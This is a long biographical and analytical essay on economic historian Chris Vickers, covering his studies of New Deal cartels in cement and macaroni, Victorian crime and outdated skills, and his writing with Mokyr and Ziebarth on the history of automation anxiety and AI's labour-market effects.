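# Chris Vickers, economic historian at Auburn University: career and work

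## Education, posts at Auburn and first papers with Nicolas Ziebarth

Chris Vickers is an economic historian at Auburn University in Alabama. Most of Vickers's research is about American factories and workers in the Great Depression, and a smaller part is about crime in Victorian England and incomes in eighteenth-century Spain. People who write about automation usually come across Vickers's name on a 2015 article about the history of fears of technology, written with Joel Mokyr and Nicolas L. Ziebarth. In June 2026, *Details about Chris Vickers*, a page on the online economics research index EconPapers, showed 275 citations to that article and 15 to Vickers's next most cited paper, which is about cement plants.

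People listen to economic historians about automation because earlier machines are the only completed cases to study. Nobody can yet observe how today's software will have changed work in fifty years, but the power loom's effects have played out and left records. The 2015 article is a broad essay on that history. Most of Vickers's other papers are much narrower, and the early ones are about whether a New Deal agency turned competing manufacturers into cartels, not about machines replacing people.

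Auburn University lists two research fields for Vickers: economic history, the study of past economies with the theory and statistical methods of economics, and applied microeconomics, statistical research on the behaviour of individual people, firms and markets. The two are hard to separate in his work because nearly every paper examines a historical question at the level of individual factories, shops or households.

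### Degrees and posts

Vickers took a BA at the University of Virginia and an MA and PhD at Northwestern University, according to Auburn University's *University Faculty*. RePEc, a bibliographic database of economics, dates the doctorate to 2013 and lists the adviser as Mokyr, a historian of technology and the Industrial Revolution who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Mokyr's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) includes Vickers among the graduate students whose theses Mokyr supervised as chair or co-chair, so Vickers may have had a second supervisor. None of these sources gives the thesis title.

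Vickers has worked at Auburn since 2013, the year of the doctorate. Vickers was an assistant professor by 2015 and an associate professor by 2020, and had tenure by February 2024, according to Mokyr's list. Vickers is now the John V. Denson II Endowed Associate Professor in the Department of Economics.

### Nicolas Ziebarth

Ziebarth co-wrote nine of the thirteen journal articles that Vickers published between 2013 and 2025. Ziebarth was also a student of Mokyr's at Northwestern, went from there to the University of Iowa, and was still at Iowa in 2015. By 2019 Ziebarth had moved to Auburn, and later held an endowed chair and headed the economics department there. The two were colleagues for some years, but they worked together before that and have continued since. Their 2025 article on firm networks, written with Loualiche, lists Ziebarth as Sam B. Cook Professor of Economics at the University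 of Missouri.

Vickers and Ziebarth almost certainly overlapped as graduate students, though Ziebarth's exact enrollment dates are unconfirmed. Their first joint paper, the cement study, came out as a conference chapter in 2012, a year before Vickers finished the doctorate. The National Science Foundation paid for the collection of the factory records at Northwestern from July 2011 to December 2012. Ziebarth's own dissertation, listed on Ziebarth's *Research* page as "Essays on the Great Depression from a Micro-Perspective", drew on the same kind of material.

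In searches for these papers, the middle initial helps distinguish Vickers's co-author from Nicolas R. Ziebarth, a health economist. ProQuest, a research database, has mixed the two up in a profile that lists both the cement study and a 2013 article on long-term absence from work.

### Why they wanted records of single factories

The grant text, reproduced on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the reason for the project. Economists had studied the Depression intensively, but almost always with figures for whole industries or whole states. Such figures hide how individual plants behaved, which matters for studying competition. If the average price of cement rises between two years, every plant may have raised its price, the plants with the lowest prices may have closed and left the average, or demand may have moved towards regions where cement was always expensive. The average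 is the same in all three cases, but only the first looks anything like a cartel.

The grant was small, at $20,000, and the plan was to collect a random sample of manufacturers along with every return from certain industries and states. Studying collusion was one of several uses for the data. Ziebarth's best-known use of them was a study of Mississippi, which straddles two districts of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Early in the Depression, the Atlanta district lent freely to banks in trouble and the St. Louis district did not, so more banks failed in the northern half of the state for reasons that had little to do with local factories. Plants cut output and hours where banks failed, but the effect lasted about two years, according to the project report in the grant record.

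All of this work used the Census of Manufactures, the US government's periodic survey of factories. The census recorded each establishment, meaning a single plant or shop, separately, even when one firm owned several. According to *Census of Manufactures Series*, in which Bresnahan, Raff and colleagues describe an archive to which Vickers and Ziebarth contributed, the Census Bureau ran the survey every second year between 1919 and 1939. The original returns survive only for 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. They show each plant's products and their value, its materials and their cost, and its employment and wages.

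That is enough to work out prices and costs for each plant. The value of a product divided by the quantity sold gives the plant's average price for the year, and spending on materials and wages divided by the same quantity gives a rough unit cost. Both are averages over twelve months, so a price war that lasted from March to May or a secret discount to one large customer would barely show up in them.

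The four surviving years happen to fall on both sides of the policy that Vickers and Ziebarth wanted to study. The returns were paper forms in the National Archives, so collecting them took manual work. Three people helped to photograph them, according to the macaroni paper's acknowledgements. The collection kept growing, and Vickers and Ziebarth published a version covering twenty-five industries as *United States Census of Manufactures, 1929-1935* (2023).

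### The National Recovery Administration and its codes

Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act (NIRA) in June 1933, after years of falling prices that many people blamed on "cutthroat" competition. Under the Act, a trade association could draw up a "code of fair competition" for its industry and apply to the President for approval. The National Recovery Administration (NRA) oversaw the system, which eventually included 765 codes and supplements.

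The codes set the minimum wages and maximum hours that workers cared about. Many also contained rules that antitrust law would normally have forbidden, such as limits on new capacity, production quotas and restrictions on pricing. The most common of these rules was open price filing, which appeared in more than 400 codes. A firm had to file its prices with the industry's central board and give notice, typically three to seven days, before changing them.

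Open filing reduces the main weakness of a cartel, which is that each member gains by secretly undercutting the others and winning their customers before they notice. If a firm must announce a price cut several days ahead, its rivals can match it on the day it takes effect. The firm then charges less without gaining customers, so it has little reason to cheat.

This may not have worked in practice, because a rule binds only firms that expect punishment for breaking it. Taylor and Klein, in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, describe a "compliance crisis" a year after the Act passed. In their account, firms at first overestimated the danger of defecting. They feared that the NRA would take away their Blue Eagle, the patriotic emblem of compliance, and that consumers would then boycott them. When this rarely happened, firms began to ignore the codes. The Supreme Court ended the system in May 1935.

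The codes could therefore plausibly have affected competition a lot or not much. Macroeconomists had argued for decades about whether the Act delayed the recovery, but Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013) pointed out in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration* that there was very little evidence that the anti-competitive rules had changed anything at individual plants.

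### Cement

Cement suits a test of collusion because it is much the same whoever makes it and too cheap for its weight to haul far, so plants compete mainly with others nearby. Chicu and colleagues used this to design a test specific to the industry, checking whether a plant's price depended on its nearest neighbour's costs.

A textbook model shows why this is informative. (It is an illustration of the logic, simpler than anything a researcher would take to the data.) Put two plants at the ends of a road of length one, with buyers spread evenly along it. Each buyer chooses the plant with the lower price after adding haulage, which costs *t* for the full length of the road. Let the plants' unit costs be *c*₁ and *c*₂. If each plant sets its own price to maximise its own profit, the first plant charges

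*p*₁ = *t* + (2*c*₁ + *c*₂)/3.

The formula includes the neighbour's cost, *c*₂, although the first plant never pays it. If the neighbour's coal becomes more expensive, the neighbour raises its price. The first plant then faces weaker competition and can raise its own price, in this formula by a third of the increase in the neighbour's cost. If the plants instead stop competing and both charge a price set by their industry's code, the neighbour's cost should no longer affect the first plant's price.

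The test uses the neighbour's cost rather than its price, which would not distinguish collusion from competition. Prices at neighbouring plants move together in either case, if only because a new highway raises demand for both. The neighbour's cost is more informative, provided the comparison also accounts for the plant's own cost, since neighbours often buy fuel and labour in the same markets.

Chicu and colleagues applied the test to plant records from all four census years and also used narrative evidence on the industry. Before the NIRA, a plant's price tended to be higher when its nearest neighbour's cost was higher, as expected among competitors. After the NIRA, they found no correlation between the two.

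I̶n̶ ̶i̶s̶o̶l̶a̶t̶i̶o̶n̶

A missing correlation is weaker evidence than a positive one, because bad data can also produce it. But the same test on the same forms had shown the link before 1933, so the data would have had to become much noisier just when the link disappeared. Timing is a more serious worry. The Act came in the middle of 1933 and industries then needed months to negotiate their codes, so the 1933 returns describe a year mostly free of them. The evidence on the codes therefore depends heavily on 1935, and the codes lost their legal force in May of that year. If cement makers had gone straight back to competing, the 1935 figures ought to show at least part of the old link. Cement makers may have continued to avoid competing after the codes lost their force, or something else about the trade may have changed between 1933 and 1935, which evidence from a single industry cannot rule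 out.

### Macaroni

A second industry, macaroni, helps with this problem. According to the project report in the grant record, economists had regarded it as the model case of an industry in which the codes achieved little. In *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, Vickers and Ziebarth (2014) re-examined the industry using the plant returns.

Vickers and Ziebarth first measured the margin between price and cost, which a successful cartel should widen. The margin did not change after the Act passed, which on its own is consistent with the older view. They then looked at how prices behaved and found three changes.

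Prices became less responsive to changes in cost. In a fully competitive market, price equals unit cost, so a one-cent rise in the cost of a pound of macaroni raises its price by a cent. A monopolist passes on less. If demand follows a straight line that reaches zero sales at a price of *a*, the monopolist's most profitable price is (*a* + *c*)/2, where *c* is the unit cost, so only half of any change in cost reaches the customer. One would therefore expect weaker pass-through if makers had begun to act together.

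Prices also varied less across plants, as would happen if a code set a minimum price. They became more persistent, meaning that a plant's price in one census better predicted its price in the next. Cartels tend to keep prices stable because every change needs a new agreement and may look like cheating.

None of these markers proves collusion. The codes also set minimum wages, which would have brought plants' costs closer together, so prices might have converged without collusion. Prices might also have become steadier because their long fall ended in 1933. The pass-through result is harder to explain without collusion, since it already compares prices with costs. The evidence is persuasive because the markers agree with each other and with the result for cement, which came from a different test.

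Vickers and Ziebarth concluded that collusion had increased even though the margin stayed flat. Both can be true because the codes raised wages while restraining competition, so makers could have used their new pricing power to cover a bigger wage bill. Measured margins are also crude, because the census recorded average costs, while the theory concerns the cost of one more unit. Still, the flat margin limits the claim, since the evidence supports the view that macaroni makers competed less but not that they grew rich by doing so.

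### Why cement and macaroni might differ

Cement makers already had considerable experience coordinating prices. According to an EBSCO reference article on the industry, their efforts began in 1902, when producers in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley founded an association to escape price wars. An attempt to base prices on Lehigh Valley costs failed. In 1907 sixteen firms established a basing-point system, in which sellers quote the price at an agreed location plus freight from there, regardless of where the cement comes from. A buyer therefore gets the same delivered price from every seller. The association collapsed, but the pricing system survived.

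This history makes it easy to believe that cement makers knew how to use a code, but a little surprising that Chicu and colleagues found competition before 1933. Their finding suggests that the basing-point system had weakened, perhaps badly, during the slump. The codes had the strongest effects in cement markets where the same firms faced one another in several places, since a firm that cut its price in one town could expect retaliation in the others.

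Macaroni travels well and comes in many shapes and qualities. A plant had no single nearest rival, so the neighbour test would have made little sense, and an agreement on the price of macaroni is harder to write and police than one on the price of a barrel of cement. The codes also differed. Taylor, whose comments Vickers and Ziebarth acknowledged in the macaroni paper, later wrote a book on the Act that describes how arrangements for wages, hours, prices and output varied widely between industries. Two industries out of hundreds cannot show what the codes did to American manufacturing as a whole, but they make it hard to maintain that the codes were ineffective, particularly as one of the two had been the standard example for that view.

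### Court outcomes in England and Wales

Vickers has published one sole-authored journal article, "Socioeconomic status and judicial disparities in England and Wales, 1870–1910", which RePEc's *Chris Vickers* page lists in *Explorations in Economic History* for 2016. In it he studies how defendants' social standing related to their treatment by the courts. This is difficult to study because poor and rich defendants were tried for different offences. A labourer charged with stealing boots and a clerk charged with embezzlement might receive different sentences from an impartial judge, so a raw gap in sentences between classes does not by itself show bias.

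Vickers studied under Mokyr and published a sole-authored article on British history three years after the doctorate, so the article could well have begun as a thesis chapter. This is a guess without the thesis title, and the cement and macaroni papers, which date from the same years at Northwestern, may also have come from the thesis.

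## The study of Victorian crime and the 2015 article with Joel Mokyr

Vickers's thesis was titled "The Economics of Crime in Victorian England", according to the notes to *Calendar of Prisoners, England and Wales, 1870, 1883, and 1910* (2024), a data set that Vickers later made public. The sole-authored article on the courts also starts in 1870 and ends in 1910, so it almost certainly grew out of the thesis, while the cement and macaroni papers probably did not.

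The calendars are registers of defendants, held in the National Archives at Kew. They list everyone who came before the higher criminal courts, the Assizes and the Quarter Sessions, but not people whom magistrates dealt with for petty offences. Vickers collected the data from photographs between May and July 2012, with funding from the Economic History Association. The data for 1883 also include the amount stolen and the victim's identity.

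### Older offenders and outdated skills

In *Economic Development and the Demographics of Criminals in Victorian England*, Vickers and Ziebarth (2016) studied how the makeup of the criminal population changed as the country industrialised. They had a draft by 2012. They mainly used records of felony trials in London from 1835 to 1913, and added data on England and Wales for the three years in the calendars.

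Vickers and Ziebarth found that the average age of offenders in the London trials rose substantially more than two other changes could explain. People were living longer, so there were more older people to commit crimes. The courts' business also changed, and if young thieves start going before magistrates instead, the average age in the higher court rises even if nobody behaves differently. The increase was also larger for crimes committed for gain than for crimes of violence, which suggests that money was part of the reason.

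They explain this with a model in which industrialisation leaves older workers with skills that no longer suit the technology in use, and some of these workers turn to crime. Age would matter because a shoemaker of fifty whose work has gone to a factory has few years left in which to learn another trade and profit from it, while an apprentice of sixteen can switch.

If that is right, the pattern should be stronger in more industrialized areas, and the data for England and Wales fit this prediction. In areas with more industry and larger urban populations, criminals were older on average and came disproportionately from medium-skilled artisan trades.

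The result for artisans is the strongest support for the explanation about skills. An average age can rise simply because fewer young people steal, and the spread of schooling might have had that effect, but schooling would not explain why artisans in particular appeared so often in the courts of industrial areas. The evidence is consistent with the explanation about skills but does not prove it, because industrial towns differed from the countryside in many ways, including policing, and a comparison between places cannot show whether the people who lost their trades were the ones who stole.

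This study is the closest link between Vickers's archival research and the debate about automation. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) cited the 2012 draft in a passage on how factories quickly wiped out the small workshops of handloom weavers and frame knitters after 1815. They suggested that some of the hardship may have led to more crime among people whose skills had lost value. The tentative wording is appropriate because the London trials in the study begin twenty years after the weavers' decline set in, and the comparison between areas begins only in 1870.

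### How the 2015 article came about

The article appeared in the summer 2015 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, in a symposium on automation. The symposium also included articles by David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and Gill Pratt, a roboticist who had managed programmes at the US defence research agency DARPA. Vickers and Ziebarth were both former students of Mokyr.

The three authors do not explain how they came to write the article, either in the text or in their short summary for the LSE Business Review. They were probably invited. Autor, who edited the journal from 2009 to 2014, called it "primarily solicited" in the annual report *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (Autor 2014), and counted only about six of the 41 articles of 2013 as having begun with an unsolicited proposal. The article was also part of a set on one theme, which editors tend to plan.

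If there was an invitation, it probably went to Mokyr first. Mokyr had published an article on technological inertia in 1992, several later ones on resistance to innovation, and a 1996 review of a book about the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the 1810s. In 2014, Mokyr published three essays against the idea that growth was ending. Vickers and Ziebarth, the two former students, had the crime draft and were already writing together. This is inference, and the idea for the article could equally have come from Vickers or Ziebarth.

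### Lost work

Mokyr and his co-authors sorted worries about technology into three kinds: that machines will take people's work, that they will make work (or life without it) degrading, and that technological progress is nearly over. The third contradicts the first two, which assume that progress will continue or speed up. They traced each worry among economists from the late eighteenth century to the Depression, then compared it with the modern version.

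The fear of losing work to machines has the longest history. In 1772 Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see machines such as saw mills, because he thought they would exclude thousands of people from useful work. In 1767 James Steuart had argued that machines would cause unemployment only if they arrived very suddenly, and that the unemployment would be temporary while the gain in productivity would last. Most later economists took some version of Steuart's view.

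David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the early nineteenth century, changed his mind in the other direction. He had believed that machinery was good for everyone, but in a chapter added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1821, he wrote that substituting it for labour was "often very injurious" to workers. His reasoning depended on the idea of a wage fund, a stock of capital from which employers pay their workers. If a mill owner has £1,000 for wages and spends £400 of it on a machine, only £600 is left to pay workers that year, however productive the machine is.

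Ricardo thought this was a rather special case. In the long run, he expected higher productivity to raise saving, and the extra capital to raise the demand for labour again. Mokyr and colleagues reported this qualification, but later in the article they called Ricardo "so terribly wrong" about machinery and the demand for labour, although by their own account he was more careful than that. They used his error as a warning to modern economists who predict the end of work. The warning also applies to predictions of job gains, since economists who could not foresee job losses correctly may be no better at foreseeing gains.

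On the historical record, the authors are on firm ground. Mass technological unemployment did not happen in the Industrial Revolution, and they gave three reasons:

- The machines could do only a limited number of the things that people did.
- They created work alongside themselves, for mechanics, for supervisors in the new factories and for accountants in firms larger than any before.
- Inventors also came up with new products, and with them whole new industries. A weaver's child could become a telegraph operator, a job that nobody in 1800 could have put in a forecast.

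The authors gave most weight to the new products, which economists of the time had essentially missed.

They also argued that workers of the time were less afraid of unemployment than the Luddite legend suggests. The Nottingham rioters were angrier about low wages and working practices than about mechanisation, and in Lancashire machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the wool-croppers in Yorkshire were clearly trying to slow mechanisation. Workers commonly complained about long hours in the factories, which would be odd if factories were destroying work.

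Charles Feinstein, whose wage estimates the article used, found that British wages barely rose before 1815 and rose by less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, or under 0.4 per cent a year. Some of the increase came from longer hours in more dangerous workplaces. Factory wages rose while the incomes of most home workers fell. Mokyr and colleagues conceded that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

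This is the article's most important concession, because a weaver who was twenty in 1815 would have been old or dead before "the long run" arrived. Vickers and his co-authors called the change "by and large a one-generation affair", which is true of the handloom trade but did not help the generation that lived through it. During the Depression, the American labour economist Ewan Clague made the same point more bluntly, predicting that age and death would in time remove the surplus of older workers.

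### Degraded work and the end of progress

The second fear has largely reversed since the Industrial Revolution. Adam Smith worried that a man who spent his life on a few simple operations would become as stupid as a person can be. Factory owners imposed fines and locked gates to train people who were used to coming and going as they pleased. Reformers objected to fixed hours and to the separation of work from home.

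Modern critics object to irregular hours and to work that intrudes on home life. The article quotes a shop worker who could not make plans because she had to ring the store each morning to find out whether she would work that day. In their LSE summary, the authors saw little reason to doubt that workers could adjust to work patterns that arguably resemble pre-industrial ones. That conclusion seems hasty, because the independent weaver had at least some control over when to work, while the shop worker waiting for a shift has very little.

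The modern form of the fear also includes having no work at all. The authors were fairly relaxed about this, because people have been working less for a long time without obvious harm. Annual hours per worker in the rich Western economies fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, and leisure has become cheaper and more varied. The authors did worry about who gets the leisure. Between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of it a week, mostly spent on television, while college graduates gained less than one. Some of those without a high school diploma had more leisure because they had no job.

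The third fear, that the great inventions are behind us, was common among economists in 2015, when growth had been slow for years. The article answered it with examples of earlier pessimism. In 1903, two years before Einstein's first paper on relativity, the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that science had already discovered its important laws. In 1938 Alvin Hansen, an American follower of Keynes, thought that innovation was running out. The article argued that innovation would continue because old technologies keep creating problems for new ones to solve, such as bacteria that resist antibiotics, because firms and nations will go on competing, and because scientists have much better tools. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, had fallen from $3 billion to about $5,000.

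### Comparative advantage and the wage

Vickers and his coauthors predicted that technology would keep raising living standards and that most workers would still have useful tasks, even alongside far more capable robots. They based the second prediction on the law of comparative advantage, which holds that two producers both gain from trade if each makes the goods for which it gives up the least of other goods, even if one producer is better at making everything. Ricardo made the principle famous in the same book that contains his chapter on machinery.

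In an invented example, a machine costs $40 an hour to run and can produce either 100 reports or 20 repairs in that time. A worker can produce one report or one repair an hour.

| | Reports an hour | Repairs an hour | Reports given up for each repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Worker | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to do one repair, it could produce five reports, while the worker could produce only one in the time he takes. The worker therefore has the comparative advantage in repairs and should specialise in them. So far the article's forecast holds, and the worker has a useful task.

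The machine does a repair for $2 ($40 divided by 20), so no customer would have reason to pay the worker more than that. The worker does one repair an hour, so he or she earns at most $2 an hour. Switching to reports would lower the limit to 40 cents. The worker would still have a task to do, but in most rich countries nobody could live on the pay.

The most the worker can charge for a repair depends on the cost of machine time. If machines were scarce and an hour of machine time cost $400, the same worker could charge up to $20. If an hour cost $4, the limit would be 20 cents. Comparative advantage determines which job the worker does, but the pay depends on how scarce machines are, and nothing in the law of comparative advantage keeps them scarce.

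In their 2015 article, Vickers, Mokyr and their coauthor called it "nonsensical" to think that computers could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage over people in every activity. They were right about comparative advantage, because a producer that gives up less to make one good gives up more to make another. But a machine can have an absolute advantage in every activity, and that is enough to cause problems for workers.

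A reasonable reply is that cheap machines also lower the price of goods. In the example, $2 buys five reports, while an hour spent writing would have produced one, so the worker still gains from the trade. If food, clothing and housing became as cheap as repairs, $2 an hour might be a decent wage. The authors expected these goods to become relatively less expensive. The reply is hardest to apply to rent, because better machines do not make land cheaper.

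In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* (2015), Autor also relied on comparative advantage, arguing that computers take over routine tasks and make people's problem-solving and creativity more valuable. But he discussed wages more directly. Timothy Taylor, the journal's managing editor, explained in *How Automation Affects Labor Markets* (Conversable Economist, 2015) that Autor observed growth in the number of low-skilled manual jobs that were hard to automate, but not in their pay, because displaced workers could easily move into them.

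Mokyr and colleagues saw a "distinct possibility" that some workers' wages would need topping up through redistribution. They also thought that governments might have to directly provide more of what the philosopher John Rawls called "primary goods", the things people need whatever their plans in life. These included food, housing, education and health care. They expected these policies to matter because displaced workers in the Industrial Revolution had received little public help. They did not estimate the cost or say who would pay.

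The article forecasts that most people will have something useful to do, but that some of them will still need public support. Readers can easily confuse these two claims. The example suggests that public support may have to play a much larger role than the article's calm tone implies.

### DeLong's horses

Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, replied to the article in September 2015 with *Technological Progress Anxiety*, which Equitable Growth published and the World Economic Forum (2015) also ran. He thought the article was well written but complained that it did not seriously engage with the main question.

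DeLong argued that the steam engine replaced muscles and the loom replaced fingers, but every such machine still needed a human brain to control it. Each new machine therefore made one human ability less valuable and another more valuable. If machines can now replace the brain as well, they may no longer make any human ability more valuable. People would be left with their smiles, as DeLong put it, and whatever brainwork computers could not yet do.

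DeLong illustrated the worry by replacing "workers" with "horses" in the article's sentence about workers having useful tasks. The horse population of the United States peaked in about the 1910s, by his recollection, and then fell sharply. Yet an economist in 1900 could have argued that a new engine would lower costs and that consumers would spend the savings on other things, creating new work for displaced horses. Horses had not become weaker or slower, and they probably still had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but their work was no longer worth the price of their feed.

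The analogy has limits because people, unlike horses, can own shares in the companies whose machines replace them, retrain for other work and vote for a minimum income. Human workers therefore need not share the horses' fate even if their labour loses most of its market value. But this argument depends on property and politics, not on comparative advantage. DeLong seems to have recognised this, since the question in the reply was about people who own no property.

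DeLong was a little unfair about the article's silence, because Mokyr and colleagues had raised the problem. They noted that the machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason, compute, read or hear, but that future machines would be able to, at least in some contexts, if artificial intelligence and robotics kept advancing as they had been. By 2026 AI systems could do all four. Mokyr and colleagues called it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different and that large parts of the labour market would suffer. They cited a theoretical model in which robots that fully replace labour reduce consumption, at least for a while, and they allowed that the result might be a political upheaval on the scale of the New Deal.

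They answered this mainly with the record of failed predictions. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin had quoted with approval a union leader's forecast that within thirty years as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour force would be needed to make everything people wanted. By 2025 the forecast had proved badly wrong. Such failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are weaker evidence about machines that can reason. The earlier forecasters were wrong in a world where machines could not reason, and the article's first explanation for the happy outcome of the Industrial Revolution was that machines could do only a few human things.

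Pratt, the roboticist in the symposium, was less calm than the historians. In Taylor's summary, he suggested that robots might improve too quickly for workers and labour markets to adjust easily. Steuart had made the same exception for sudden change in 1767, and it may be the part of the old debate that holds up best today.

### Citations and the Nobel prize

In February 2026, RePEc listed 301 citations of Vickers's work. The 2015 article had 263 of them, or about 87 per cent, and the crime study had eight.

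Part of the reason must be the journal, which aims at economists outside an article's own specialty and has been free to read online since 2011. The subject also helped, because studies of robots and employment multiplied in the following years. Recent works that cite Vickers include papers on industrial robots in China, the taxation of AI, the effect of robots on the meaning of work, and the slowdown in productivity, so researchers are still studying all three of the fears the article discusses. Citation counts don't measure agreement, since an economist can cite the article for its history while rejecting its forecast.

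The 2015 article is number 90 of the 95 on a publication list that Mokyr drew up in June 2016. In 2025 Mokyr shared the Nobel prize with Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. The prize recognised his work, developed in books and articles over several decades, on what makes technological progress and growth last. It made the article's first author more famous, but it doesn't show whether most workers will keep useful tasks, or what those tasks will pay.

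## The 2019 United Nations paper on lessons for artificial intelligence

In *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (2019), Vickers and Ziebarth returned to the history they had covered with Mokyr in 2015. The earlier article was mostly about what economists had thought of new machines. In the 2019 paper, Vickers and Ziebarth asked what governments had done about those machines and what they might need to do about AI now.

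They wrote the paper as background for the United Nations' *World Economic and Social Survey 2018*, and the Department of Economic and Social Affairs published it as a working paper in March 2019. They thanked Mokyr but said he was not responsible for the result. The paper is the fullest treatment of AI in Vickers's published work.

The paper is easy to miss because RePEc mistakenly credits it to Guillán Montero and Le Blanc and leaves it off Vickers's page. The title page and the UN's catalogue both name Vickers and Ziebarth.

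### Long delays and rearranged factories

The paper covers Britain from 1770 to 1830, the United States from 1860 to 1930, and the spread of computers in Western countries from 1970 to 2000. Its main historical claim is that decades pass between a great invention and any visible effect on the whole economy. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added little to British growth before 1830, according to estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that Vickers and Ziebarth cite. Engineers first had to develop further inventions, such as high-pressure steam.

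Economists call steam a general purpose technology, meaning an invention whose effects spread through the whole economy. Vickers and Ziebarth argue that the benefits of a new technology are delayed mainly because it first needs complementary investments in roads, reorganised workplaces, skills and laws. Cars, for example, needed roads and zoning rules for new subdivisions before they could contribute much to the growth of suburbs.

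Electricity shows how this works inside a factory. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and the machines had to stand where belts from the shaft could reach them. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel and changed little else. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That meant redesigning the building and retraining the workers, and few owners would do so while the old plant still ran. As late as 1919, more than half of American manufacturing establishments did not use electricity.

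The explanation is convincing for electricity, but it can't be used to predict how long a delay will last. The delay was about sixty years for steam, while a model that the paper cites has output rising five to seven years after a breakthrough. In the meantime, a technology that still lacks its complements looks the same in the statistics as one that will never have much effect. Economists who were puzzled by the small effect of computers in the 1980s were told to be patient. American productivity growth then recovered to about 2.2 per cent a year in the 1990s, but this was only close to the historical average, and growth soon fell back. Vickers and Ziebarth suspected that the computer revolution was already over and had been a disappointment.

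### Parliament's flexibility and America's disability insurance

Complementary investments can include changes in the law, and the paper's best example is the British Parliament. Old restrictions limited what owners could do with much of England's land. An owner could petition Parliament for an act lifting them, and a farm on the edge of London could then become housing. In France before the Revolution, lawsuits over overlapping rights kept people from draining marshes that would have made good farmland. Vickers and Ziebarth conclude that property rights can be too strong for growth as well as too weak, and that Britain did well because Parliament could change the rules without people fearing that it would confiscate property at will.

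But some people did lose their rights when the enclosure acts turned common pasture into private farms. One estimate puts the net gain from enclosure at around 1.5 per cent of national income in 1770, but villagers could no longer graze animals on the commons, and the historian E. P. Thompson called it "class robbery". The paper reports this fairly, but the villagers' losses complicate its lesson, because the Parliament that landowners trusted was made up largely of landowners, and villagers would have had less reason to trust it.

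Vickers and Ziebarth separate deliberate responses like these from "passive" ones, in which an old programme ends up handling a new problem. Their modern example is Social Security Disability Insurance, which pays Americans whose disabilities prevent them from working. Nobody designed it for factory workers who had lost their jobs to machines or imports. Yet as manufacturing employment declined, many more people applied, and the share of the population receiving benefits rose from 2.2 per cent in 1985 to 4.8 per cent in 2014. Looser eligibility rules account for some of the increase. (The paper traces the programme to the Social Security Act of 1935. Congress in fact added disability insurance in 1956, but the legislators of 1956 did not foresee this use either.)

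The example supports the claim that governments improvise, and it also shows the risk of improvising. To qualify, a laid-off machinist has to show that he cannot work, even though he may need a different job. Vickers and Ziebarth judged the American response to computers and globalisation a failure overall. They attributed much of the success of earlier transitions to luck, because a booming industry happened to be hiring at the right time.

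### What the paper expected from AI

Vickers and Ziebarth took their definition of AI from the economist Matt Taddy. Taddy describes an AI as a system that takes in "human-level knowledge", for instance by reading text or interpreting images, and uses it to automate and speed up tasks that only people could do before. Machine learning is just the part of the system that recognises patterns. This definition fits the language models of 2026 better than it fitted most of the software on sale in 2019.

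Vickers and Ziebarth thought AI might become a general purpose technology. But in 2019, as with the computer before it, productivity was growing slowly despite the technology's advances, which included programs that translated languages and beat the best Go players. One popular explanation was that official statistics miss the value of free services such as search and email. Vickers and Ziebarth rejected it because even a very optimistic estimate valued these services at 3 per cent of total income, which would explain at most a third of the $3 trillion in output missing after a decade of slow growth.

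They had more sympathy for the idea that the gains were going to a small part of the economy, sometimes through activities such as high-frequency trading that enrich the trader and do little for anyone else. Following a 2017 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, they accepted that delay was a large part of the answer. Neural networks were decades old, and the standard method for training them had been around since the 1980s, but they became widely useful only with cheap graphics chips, cloud computing and very large data sets.

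The paper is a little less confident about jobs than the 2015 article. It does not repeat the argument from comparative advantage, but reviews recent theoretical models and finds that none guarantees work for people in the long run. In one, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, people keep inventing new tasks while machines take over old ones, and if labour is expensive enough, machines eventually do all the tasks. The paper also quotes Lawrence Summers's conjecture that some kinds of labour may not "earn a subsistence income", which is close to what DeLong had complained was missing in 2015.

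Vickers and Ziebarth were "relatively optimistic" that there would be no widespread mass unemployment for at least the next several decades, mainly because new technologies had always led to jobs that nobody could have imagined. They made a large exception for "truly human-level" AI, which might change so much that history would be of little use, but it seemed "quite far off". They also pointed out that Malthus's gloomy model of population had been roughly right for all of history until he wrote it down, but not afterward. Optimism drawn from earlier industrial revolutions could fail in the same way.

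### Advice to rich and poor countries

Vickers and Ziebarth refused to offer a list of policies because they thought such lists had failed in development economics and would fail here. For rich countries, they mostly raised the question of how people would live if work were scarce and goods abundant. Clubs, churches and other voluntary groups might have to provide the structure that jobs give people now.

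They wanted more experiments with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, but warned governments against adopting one before understanding its effects. One attraction was that people could take the money anywhere. A public job or local relief tends to keep people where they are, and in the past many had escaped poverty by moving from the farm to the city. They also doubted that the United States would ever agree to a public employment programme large enough to hire everyone who lost work to machines.

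Vickers and Ziebarth thought that if work did disappear, sharing out goods "should be relatively easy", since the goods would be so cheap. This is one of the paper's weaker passages, because somebody still has to vote for redistribution even when it is affordable, and people whose labour nobody needs cannot win it by going on strike. Vickers and Ziebarth partly saw this difficulty. They noted that the owners of the machines might become rich enough to corrupt democratic politics, and suggested looking for ways to limit the concentration of wealth in advance.

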